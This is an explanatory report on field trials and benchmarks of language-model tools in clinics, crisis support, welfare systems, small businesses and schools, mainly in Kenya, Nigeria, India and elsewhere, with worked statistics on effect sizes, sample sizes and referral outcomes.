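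The improvement in the records depended on a lot of support. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance, and officers left many red alerts unresolved. Replies had become slow because so many clinicians were using the tool at once, so Penda rewrote the software to return them in under three seconds on average. Managers and colleagues then coached the officers and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it. The 13% reduction in treatment errors is therefore the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. OpenAI funded the study, and its researchers worked for OpenAI, Penda or the county government.

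### Recovery after two weeks

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial in Penda's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A patient counted as a *treatment failure* if they came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors judged these cases without knowing which group the patient was in.

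Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The results are therefore compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure with the tool to 8% higher.

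The records were again better with the tool. The family doctors reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it. Agweyu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of better care as well as better documentation. But the software let officers copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, so the ratings partly reflect the model's writing.

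Some of the tool's effects had little to do with recovery. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, but this subgroup was so small that the difference could be due to chance. Across all patients, adjusted spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, while the model cost $0.04. This suggests a saving, although the $0.04 doesn't include the software, maintenance or training.

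Doctors found treatment errors in about half of Penda's records in one study, but only about 2% of patients failed treatment in the other. The studies covered different patients, but the gap is probably mainly because most primary care patients get better within two weeks anyway. Someone with a cold who receives an unnecessary antibiotic will still recover. Someone with untreated high blood pressure may feel fine on day 14 and have a stroke years later. Treatment failure is much closer to what patients care about than a rating of their notes, but it misses both kinds of error.

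### How the adjusted result can reverse the raw one

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio favoured it. This can happen when the two groups are spread differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment was more likely to fail at clinics like Zimmerman for other reasons, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was.

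An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, failures | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B, failures | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool prevents a fifth of failures in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients treated with it attend the riskier clinic. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this problem. The trial's statistical model made a similar comparison and also allowed for some officers having more failures than others.

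The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide. But Agweyu and colleagues did not publish failures by group for each clinic, so readers can't see which clinics caused the reversal. They report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be, because their model estimates each clinic's result partly from the others, which pulls them all towards the overall average. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. Failures were few, so even this small number of missing patients could affect the comparison.

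### How large would a decisive trial have to be?

A null result means the researchers can't rule out that the difference is zero, but there may still be one. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so five fewer per 1,000 would mean about 2,000 fewer failures each year.

Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Smaller effects need far more patients. A standard approximation for the number in each group is

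n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × D / 0.9

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.9 allows for losing a tenth of patients. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so a second patient adds less information than a patient of a different officer would. The *design effect*, D, adjusts for this, and the trial's planners set it at 1.5.

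| Failure rate falls from 2% to | Relative reduction | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | about 7,700 |
| 1.5% | 25% | about 36,000 |
| 1.74% | 13% | about 142,000 |

The trial's target of 9,000 was enough only for the first row. The last row shows the number needed if failures fell by the same proportion as treatment errors did in the 2025 study.

Running the same trial for longer would not solve this, because the design effect grows as each officer sees more patients. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how similar one officer's patients are. With about 90 patients per officer, a design effect of 1.5 implies that ρ is about 0.0056. On these assumptions, 103 officers would be too few to reliably detect even a 25% reduction, however many patients they saw. At 90 patients per officer, the trial in the last row would need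 nearly 1,600 officers, and Penda has just over 100. A decisive trial would therefore have to include many more clinics, probably from several organisations.

Deaths and hospital admissions are clearer outcomes but even rarer, occurring in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. Two outside academics estimated that detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms, though reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool.

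### A second examination in Kano

Another approach is to compare two plans for the same patient, which removes the differences between clinics and between patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) does this for 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health extension worker, who has a three-year diploma focused on prevention and basic care, examined the patient and wrote a plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. A doctor then independently examined and treated the patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

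The workers said the advice had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans. The share was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often (35.8% instead of 38.3%) but included more tests that the doctors considered useless (10.2 per 100 patients instead of 8.0).

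Abaluck and colleagues also asked three academic doctors to review the written records of 59 patients, with two doctors reading each case. These reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the share was 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The doctors who had examined the same patients found errors in 93% of the original plans, and the share fell by only 4 points after revision, which was not statistically significant.

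The comparison suggests that reviewers of records can overrate a model's help. Reviewers see only the notes, while the treating doctor knows more about the patient. A plan that fits the notes will therefore look good to a reviewer even if the notes leave out something important.

But other explanations are possible. The 59 patients were not typical, because Abaluck and colleagues chose cases where the examining doctor had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different. The academic doctors also had four years of postgraduate training, so they may have recognised benefits that the examining doctors missed.

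Much of the disagreement seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose plans the model often changed. The academic doctors valued this extra care more than the examining doctors did, who may have thought it had little to do with the patient's complaint or that the patient wouldn't keep up the treatment. The researchers had instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition. Yet in a sample reply to a patient with joint pain, its first recommendation was to recheck and manage her blood pressure. Whether this was good advice depends on whether the clinic's job is to treat the current complaint or to prevent a later stroke.

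The paper doesn't name the model that gave the advice, and two related documents name different ones. The trial's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), lists the 12 September 2024 version of o1-mini and states that the team used it in all cases. The summary in *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) lists "GPT4". The registry entry is more likely to be right because it names an exact version. Both o1-mini and the GPT-4o used in Kenya are now well behind the best models, so current ones might give better advice.

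### Checking the plans against laboratory tests

Doctors can be wrong too, so Abaluck and colleagues offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, whether or not anyone had ordered one. The results show which cases each plan would have caught. The doctor's column counts the tests that the examining doctor requested before seeing any results.

| | Original plan | Revised plan | Doctor's plan |
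|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria: cases tested, of 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Malaria: unnecessary tests | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| Urinary infection: cases tested, of 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Urinary infection: unnecessary tests | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| Anaemia: cases tested, of 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Anaemia: unnecessary tests | 37 | 60 | 16 |

("Unnecessary" here means that the test was negative or the patient had no relevant symptoms. A negative test can still be a sensible precaution.)

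With the model's advice, workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests. They also ordered 36 more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions and caught one extra case of each. At about 50 cents a test, the extra testing might be worth the money, but the model was not good at identifying which patients to test. The share of cases with the wrong treatment for these three conditions fell only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0%.

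The table also shows that doctors are an imperfect standard. They ordered a test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia, so a plan can match the doctor's and still miss the disease. The laboratory results avoid this problem but cover only three conditions. The study also took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare. Cutting tests would be riskier when malaria is common.

### Can health workers tell good advice from bad?

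Developers often answer worries about wrong advice by pointing out that a trained person makes the final decision. This safeguard works only if the person rejects bad suggestions more often than good ones. In Kano, the model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. The workers followed about a third of all suggestions.

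Dividing the number of suggestions they followed by the number they received gives the following rates:

| Type of suggestion | Followed, if it moved the plan closer to the doctor's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Care advice | 34% | 11% |
| Further questions or examination | 24% | 23% |

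Overall, the workers barely filtered the advice. For each patient, they accepted an average of 0.74 changes that moved the plan closer to the doctor's and 0.44 that moved it away, which helps explain why so much revision achieved so little. But they did better with prescriptions and care advice than the overall figure suggests. Many of the helpful suggestions were to ask or examine something else, and workers rarely followed those. With laboratory tests they showed almost no ability to discriminate. (GPT-5 sorted the suggestions and judged which ones the workers had followed, so the percentages are approximate.)

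A worker can also turn good advice into a mistake. In one case, the model told the worker to confirm that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The patient did have malaria, but the worker responded to the advice by removing the test from the plan and keeping the drug.

Some of the bad advice came from incomplete notes, as in the Oxford study of lay users. When Abaluck and colleagues replaced the worker's description of the patient with the doctor's and ran the model again, its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's.

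In Kenya, the main problem seems to have been that officers didn't take good advice. Agweyu and colleagues had the panel review 1,000 of the model's red alerts. The panel judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and did not follow 23%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

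These figures aren't directly comparable with those from Kano. Red alerts cover only what the model classifies as serious, and the panel judged them from records, without examining the patients. A suggestion can look safe and appropriate in the records and still differ from what a doctor who examined the patient would do. A review of alerts also misses mistakes that never triggered one. In the 2025 study, doctors found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where the model's last check of the treatment was green. An officer who treats a green tick as approval would miss many of these errors.

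More training alone may not solve the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Some received correct suggestions, and others received suggestions with serious, deliberate errors. About 70% of each group consulted the model, and those who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the paper on the trial, reports that the physicians came from several medical institutions in Pakistan.

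Good advice can also raise scores substantially in this kind of test. The university LUMS reports that in a separate trial with 58 physicians in Pakistan, those who used GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those without it. The two results are consistent, because people who tend to accept a model's advice will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. Neither trial measured whether patients recovered.

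### What these clinics already had

The Kenyan and Nigerian clinics were short of doctors, but they had other resources that understaffed clinics often lack. Staff typed their notes into an electronic record, which the model read. Penda's record system is hosted online, so a lost connection could cut off access to both the record and the advice. A clinic with a paper register couldn't use either tool without first changing how its staff work. Even Penda had to coach some officers to type during the visit, because they were used to filling in the record after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

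Both organisations also had laboratories, so staff could often act on a suggestion to run a test. The Nigerian researchers gave the model a list of available tests. The median visit to Penda lasted 11 minutes, with or without the tool, which leaves some time to read a warning. Officers might ignore more warnings in a clinic where each patient gets three minutes.

The Kenyan trial's patients were easier to follow up than many would be elsewhere, because it excluded anyone the researchers couldn't contact afterwards. It also excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral. In Kano, a doctor treated every patient, which protected them but meant the study couldn't show what would happen if the worker's plan were the only one. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, acknowledge that the workers were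 better trained than average and knew nobody would carry out their plans.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in weaker clinics, because Penda's standards were already high. An earlier system of automatic reminders and other work on quality had raised the share of care that followed guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Toyama's theory of technology as an amplifier predicts that the tool would help less in weaker clinics, because they would have less coaching and fewer ways to act on the advice. All 16 clinics in the trial belonged to one well-run urban network, so the trial can't show which prediction is right.

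Research with less specialised health workers is under way. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda and compared five models' answers with those of local clinicians. The comparison doesn't show what the workers would do with the answers. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) describes a study in Nigeria that is meant to measure how a voice assistant affects community health extension workers' decisions and patient safety. Workers could speak to the assistant instead of typing a full record, but its advice would then depend on accurate speech recognition.

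## What happens when the help an evaluation counts on is missing?

Health workers in Nairobi and Kano could act on much of a model's advice because they had laboratories and, in Kano, a doctor who saw every patient. Someone asking a chatbot at home may have neither. The safest reply is then often to tell the person to call an ambulance, see a doctor or ring a crisis line. Most tests give the model credit for that advice alone, on the assumption that somebody will answer the call and that the patient can reach the doctor.

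### How HealthBench scores a referral

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 scoring criteria. Each criterion applies to one conversation and is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is its total points divided by the most it could earn.

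Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) test their own company's medical assistant in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. The paper reproduces an example in which a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint and that the patient's blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment.

| Criterion | Points available | Assistant's points |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 |
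| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | 0 |

The assistant scores −3 out of 25, or −0.12. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have gained 10 points and avoided losing 10, for a score of 17 out of 25, or 0.68. That weighting makes sense in a hospital with an intensive care team. In a clinic with one nurse, hours from the nearest hospital, opening with the call for help would still be worth 20 points, while the fluids and the dose, which the nurse could act on, would be worth 15.

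HealthBench partly addresses the problem. One of its seven themes covers emergency referrals, including unnecessary ones, and another tests whether a model adapts its advice to places with different diseases and fewer resources. But its criteria often assume that a particular country's services are available.

### The same answer under two countries' rules

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and compared the adapted criteria with a plain machine translation. In one conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, the user has acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. Its reply scored 0.51 under the translated criteria, which still listed Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the adapted ones.

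The researchers collected 54 replies to this conversation from 18 models. None met the translated criterion for calling emergency services, worth 9 points, but 48 met the Japanese version. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the emergency number.

A buyer comparing models could easily miss this, because the two versions of the benchmark ranked the models in much the same order. When the grader scored identical replies under both versions, its verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria and on 7.3% of the criteria that were the same in both, so some of the difference is noise.

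Japan has ambulances, so a developer can fix the chest-pain criterion by changing the emergency number. Other criteria need more work. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) found that 60% of HealthBench's criteria need adapting for Japan or don't fit its health system at all. The chest-pain criterion would probably need deeper changes for a country with few ambulances, where no emergency number would make it useful.

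Cost can be as much of a barrier as distance. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot about sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. When asked how much it costs to have a contraceptive coil fitted, Myna Bolo answered that government hospitals do it free and that pharmacies sell the coil for about 150 to 300 rupees. It lost points because the criteria called for American insurance rules and prices in dollars. A woman in Mumbai who received an answer that met those criteria might not learn that she could have the coil fitted free.

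Dey and colleagues give examples but don't count how many of the low scores were unfair, and some may have been deserved. One user had given birth two weeks earlier, cried every day, and wrote that she had no idea whether she could see a doctor. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor. The criteria called for examples of antidepressants, which Dey and colleagues reasonably say a chatbot should not suggest without a consultation. But only the referral was likely to lead to treatment for postpartum depression, and she had already said she might not be able to see a doctor.

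### Crisis lines in safety tests

Tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal users also give credit for referrals. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which one language model plays the user and another rates the conversation on five dimensions, including whether the chatbot guides the user to human support. The test deliberately scores only the text and ignores anything staff do outside the conversation. A chatbot that prints a telephone number could therefore get the same rating as a service whose staff phone the user.

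ChatGPT users have to call a crisis line themselves and explain everything again. OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* states that the company does not share conversations with crisis lines.

Chatbots now refer users to help so consistently that testing for a referral barely distinguishes them. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Every conversation included a referral, and 99.8% of the first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. In *The Goldilocks Zone*, an older test that used different questions, only 24% of replies gave a crisis-line number.

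The scripted user then refused outside help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals. Persistence alone isn't a good measure of safety, though, because after the user changed the subject, Gemini asked whether the user was safe in only 0.7% of its replies.

The chatbots rarely asked why the user was refusing outside help. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek it, 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping them. The scripted user mostly just preferred talking to the chatbot, and a real person might give a reason without being asked. But someone who is ashamed to say they can't afford a call, or who tried the helpline last week and got no answer, may explain only if asked.

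Calling an emergency number can also be dangerous in countries that treat a suicide attempt as a crime, because the call could bring the police. Research on what people want from a chatbot in a crisis may not apply in those countries. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), for example, studied only people in the United States and notes that self-harm is not illegal there.

### Numbers for the wrong country

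Everyone in the Oxford trial lived in the UK, where the emergency number is 999. Bean and colleagues report that in one conversation, the model gave the participant part of a US phone number and also recommended calling "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. A scorer who checked only for a referral would have given the model credit.

In 2025, researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland studied the problem more systematically by sending increasingly alarming messages to 29 chatbot apps, most of them marketed as mental health support. Scienceline, a science news site, reports that 23 of the apps suggested emergency care, and 18 of those first gave phone numbers for another country. Most of the numbers were American, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. Even after the researchers gave their location, only slightly more than half of the apps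 gave the right number.

Many of those apps probably used weaker models than today's. Nepal and colleagues tested newer ones, but they used an English script and did not check whether the phone numbers suited the user's country. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave numbers for the United States and the UK and a website for finding help elsewhere. A sample reply in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) gives numbers for the United States, Canada and the UK, and tells everyone else to contact local emergency services. Someone in Sierra Leone would still have to find a number during a crisis, perhaps with no data left on the phone.

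Developers can largely fix wrong phone numbers by keeping a current list for each country and asking users where they are. A test across countries could check the list cheaply, but there seems to be no large published test of this kind for 2026 models. Testers would also have to call the numbers, including at night, to check that someone answers.

### Does a chatbot's advice change when the patient can't get to care?

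Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues varied barriers to care in their 2026 *Nature Medicine* test of ChatGPT Health. They wrote 60 patient cases and presented each in 16 versions, for 960 replies in total. Some versions mentioned barriers such as having no insurance or transport, according to MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test*. Three physicians had independently judged how urgent each case was. Other researchers later criticised the test's multiple-choice format.

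ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of about half of the emergencies and recommended too much urgency in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that barriers to care had no significant effect on the tool's recommendations. The recommendations did become much less urgent when the message played down the symptoms.

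The lack of an effect is partly good news. A burst appendix is just as urgent for a patient without a car, and advising a patient to wait because they are poor would be dangerous. But two replies that recommend the same urgency can differ greatly in how much they help. One might only tell the patient to go to the emergency department, while the other also explains how to get there, which hospitals treat people who can't pay, and what to do on the way. A test that scores only urgency would rate them equally.

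Both kinds of error can also do more harm in a poor setting. A patient with a mild rash might spend a week's income on an unnecessary journey, and a patient wrongly reassured by the model may have nobody nearby to notice the mistake.

### From a positive result to treatment in Rwanda

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda that measured how many patients followed up on a referral. Researchers used AI to screen 827 people with diabetes for eye disease, and the 275 the AI flagged for referral entered the trial. One group, chosen at random, got the result immediately, while the other waited three to five days for a person to grade the images. The referral appointment was attended by 51.5% of the immediate group and 39.6% of the group that waited (Onyeze and colleagues).

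The share of all sick people who reach care is the share the screening detects multiplied by the share of those detected who attend. The trial did not mainly test accuracy, but a 90% detection rate is a reasonable assumption because other systems in the same review detected about 91–93% of cases.

| Cases detected | Patients who attend | Cases that reach care |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39.6% (delayed result) | 36% |
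| 100% | 39.6% (delayed result) | 40% |
| 90% | 51.5% (immediate result) | 46% |
| 100% | 51.5% (immediate result) | 52% |

On these figures, fewer patients would reach care with a perfect model that gave slow results than with an imperfect one that gave immediate results. An accuracy test would not measure the benefit of the AI's faster results, since both groups had the same screening and differed in when they heard the result. It also would not show that nearly half of the referred patients did not go to the appointment, even in the better group.

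The trial was small, and its result only just reached statistical significance. If the two groups were about equal in size, the real difference in attendance could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 24 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that people with the disease are as likely to attend as people the model flagged by mistake.

Attendance was even lower in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening at the point of care*, where 29% of the patients referred to a retina specialist went. At that rate, if a model detected 90% of cases, only 26% of all cases would reach a specialist. A trial of 2,364 people in Tanzania measures attendance rather than assuming it, because its main outcome is the share of people who truly have the disease and go to the eye clinic (*Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*).

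### Who corrects an unfair decision?

Some AI systems make decisions about people, such as whether a family qualifies for subsidised food. *Recourse* is a way to challenge such a decision and have it corrected. Tests of algorithmic fairness usually compare error rates between groups, but two groups can have the same error rate even though one has lawyers and a working appeals office and the other has neither.

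In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) argue that fairness research takes Western institutions for granted. Their example is facial recognition, where evidence of bias led to bans and moratoria in the United States. Researchers there had public datasets and freedom-of-information laws, companies were fairly responsive to complaints, some officials worked on technology policy, and journalists investigated. Sambasivan and colleagues say these conditions may not hold in much of the rest of the world. They also point out that many fairness measures borrow concepts from American anti-discrimination law. Such law protects people only if a court or regulator enforces it.

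One study drew on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalised communities in India. Many said that AI systems had removed the local officials and frontline workers who used to help people sort out mistakes. When a central server stops a welfare payment, one interviewee said, communities "don't know who to go to to fix the problem". Data for checking the systems were also scarce, because the government often did not publish what it collected. The interviews show how experienced observers saw the problem, but not how many people it affected.

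The south Indian state of Telangana, for example, used software called Samagra Vedika, which links government records, to check who qualified for subsidised food. In *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (Al Jazeera, 2024), Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi describe a family that lost its ration card after the software confused the husband with a car owner who had a similar name.

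In 2022, after an activist went to court, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the ration cards it had cancelled. Officials found that 15,471 (about 7.5%) of the first 205,734 applicants they rechecked were eligible. The figure doesn't separate the software's mistakes from those of officials, and it leaves out people who never applied for a recheck. The court did provide recourse, but some families had gone years without their rations, a delay that a fairness test run before launch would not have measured.

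### Two services that supply their own backstop

Some services provide the help themselves instead of assuming it exists. PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers run by the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, uses AI to sort questions by urgency. It passes messages that mention danger signs to a help desk, whose staff can contact the mother and direct her to care. If the model's answer is unclear, they can still find out what is wrong. The mother still needs a clinic she can reach, and the help desk needs enough staff as more mothers join.

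A Utah pilot that began in October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. The safeguard is physician review, which decreases as the AI treats more patients. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and a weekly sample from then on.

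Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with 1 patient in 200, and physicians recognise every mistake they see. The chance that at least one mistake appears among the first 100 patients is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%. Among the first 500, it is about 92%. The first stage protects those 100 patients well but could easily end without revealing the problem. The second stage is much more likely to reveal it, but only after a patient has received the wrong prescription. Finding the problem that late may be acceptable for acne creams but would be harder to justify for insulin.

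The Utah review assumes a supply of physicians that a rural district may not have. PROMPTS relies on a central help desk that can serve many places, so it may be easier to copy where doctors are scarce. But the help desk staff can't examine anyone, whereas an acne patient in Utah can probably see a doctor if the AI gets it wrong.

Even a service with its own staff may depend on other care. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* examined an American mental health chatbot that passes at-risk users to clinicians. All participants were employed and insured, and most of those who screened positive for suicide risk said they were already receiving psychiatric care. The service could have worse results for people with no other care.

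### Should a chatbot still refer people by default?

The case for referral is strong even where services are poor. A chatbot can't examine a patient, and in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji comments that human clinicians currently do better at real-world triage. A model that misjudges emergencies could do serious harm if it also tried to manage them. A chatbot also usually can't tell whether care is out of reach. A patient may wrongly believe that a hospital will turn her away, and she could die if the chatbot accepts her view.

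Wojciech Pichowicz, one of the Wroclaw researchers, says a chatbot should tell suicidal users plainly that it cannot help and that they should call professionals immediately. The findings of Nepal and colleagues give some support to this worry about chatbots replacing human help. The chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*, from the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans, notes that chatbots may be a "better than nothing" option out of hours, but also warns of significant risks.

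These arguments support including a referral, but not leaving out all other advice. A reply can tell a mother to take her child to hospital now and also explain what to do if she can't get there. The danger is that some parents who could have reached a hospital will follow the backup advice instead.

Suppose hospital treatment is worth 100 points to a patient and good care at home is worth 20. With a plain referral, a share *q* of patients reach the hospital and the rest get no useful care. Adding home advice helps those who can't go, but a further share *d* of all patients now stay at home when they would otherwise have gone. The longer reply is better if

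20(1 − *q*) > 80*d*, or *d* < (1 − *q*)/4

If 95% of patients would reach the hospital, the home advice does more harm than good when it keeps more than 1.25 in 100 patients at home. If only 40% would, that threshold rises to 15 in 100. The plain referral could therefore be the right default in London but the wrong one in a district without ambulances, even with the same model and illness. The values of 100 and 20 are invented. For an illness that nobody can treat at home, the second value would be close to zero and there would be no case for adding the advice.

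## What have field trials in schools, farms and small businesses found?

In the medical trials, health workers' opinions and written records improved more clearly than patients' health did. Outside medicine, researchers have measured how language models affect profits and exam marks, and are starting to measure their effects on harvests. They usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely results vary between people. A gain of 0.2 SD would move an average pupil past about 8 in every 100 classmates.

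### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, report a trial with 640 Kenyan business owners. Half got a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, and the other half got links to free business guides. Hardly anyone seems to have used the guides, so the trial in effect compared the adviser with no help. The owners reported their revenue and profits three times beforehand and four times in the two months afterwards.

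| Owners | Effect on revenue and profits | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 SD | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Below-average performers at the start | −0.09 SD | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Above-average performers at the start | +0.19 SD | −0.02 to 0.38 |

The loss for performers below the median is equivalent to a fall of nearly 10% in revenue or profit, and the gain for those above it is equivalent to a rise of about 15%. The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups is less likely to be.

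The final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. It drops the researchers' earlier explanation that weaker performers had asked about harder problems. In examples that Otis and colleagues chose to illustrate the pattern, weaker performers advertised and offered discounts, which lose money unless they bring in enough new customers. A stronger performer found another source of power for blackouts and opened a salon beside his computer shop.

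Neither the usage figures nor the answers would have revealed the problem. About 90% of weaker performers sent the adviser a question, compared with 86% of stronger ones. The developers had told the model to offer three to five suggestions each time, so owners had to choose from a list, like participants in the Oxford medical trial. A single definite recommendation might have suited weaker performers better, but the trial didn't test that.

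The average effect also depends on who takes part. If the effects in the table held for another group of owners, the average would turn negative once weaker performers made up more than about 68% of the group. That could easily happen in a wider rollout, because this sample was unusually well prepared. Its members had answered a Facebook advertisement, 53% had finished college, and 36% already used ChatGPT every week. The team also taught them to describe their business in detail when asking a question, and regularly reminded them to use the adviser. Without that support, owners might have used the adviser less, which could have reduced both the harm to weaker performers and the benefit to stronger ones.

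### After-school English in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank programme in nine state schools in Benin City. For six weeks in 2024, students aged about 15 could attend two 90-minute English sessions a week after school. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. A teacher started each session with a prepared prompt that told the model to act as a tutor instead of simply giving answers, then walked around to keep the pairs on task.

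The researchers drew lots among the students who had signed up. Those who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations (SD) higher in English than those who didn't. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on their schools' exam, which covered the whole year's work. The second result is especially useful because the schools ran that exam independently of the programme.

The World Bank team equates the English gain with a year and a half of ordinary schooling, though an average student who gained 0.24 SD would overtake only about 9 in every 100 classmates. The conversion divides the gain by what students normally learn in a year, which *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts at only 0.15 to 0.21 SD in poorer countries.

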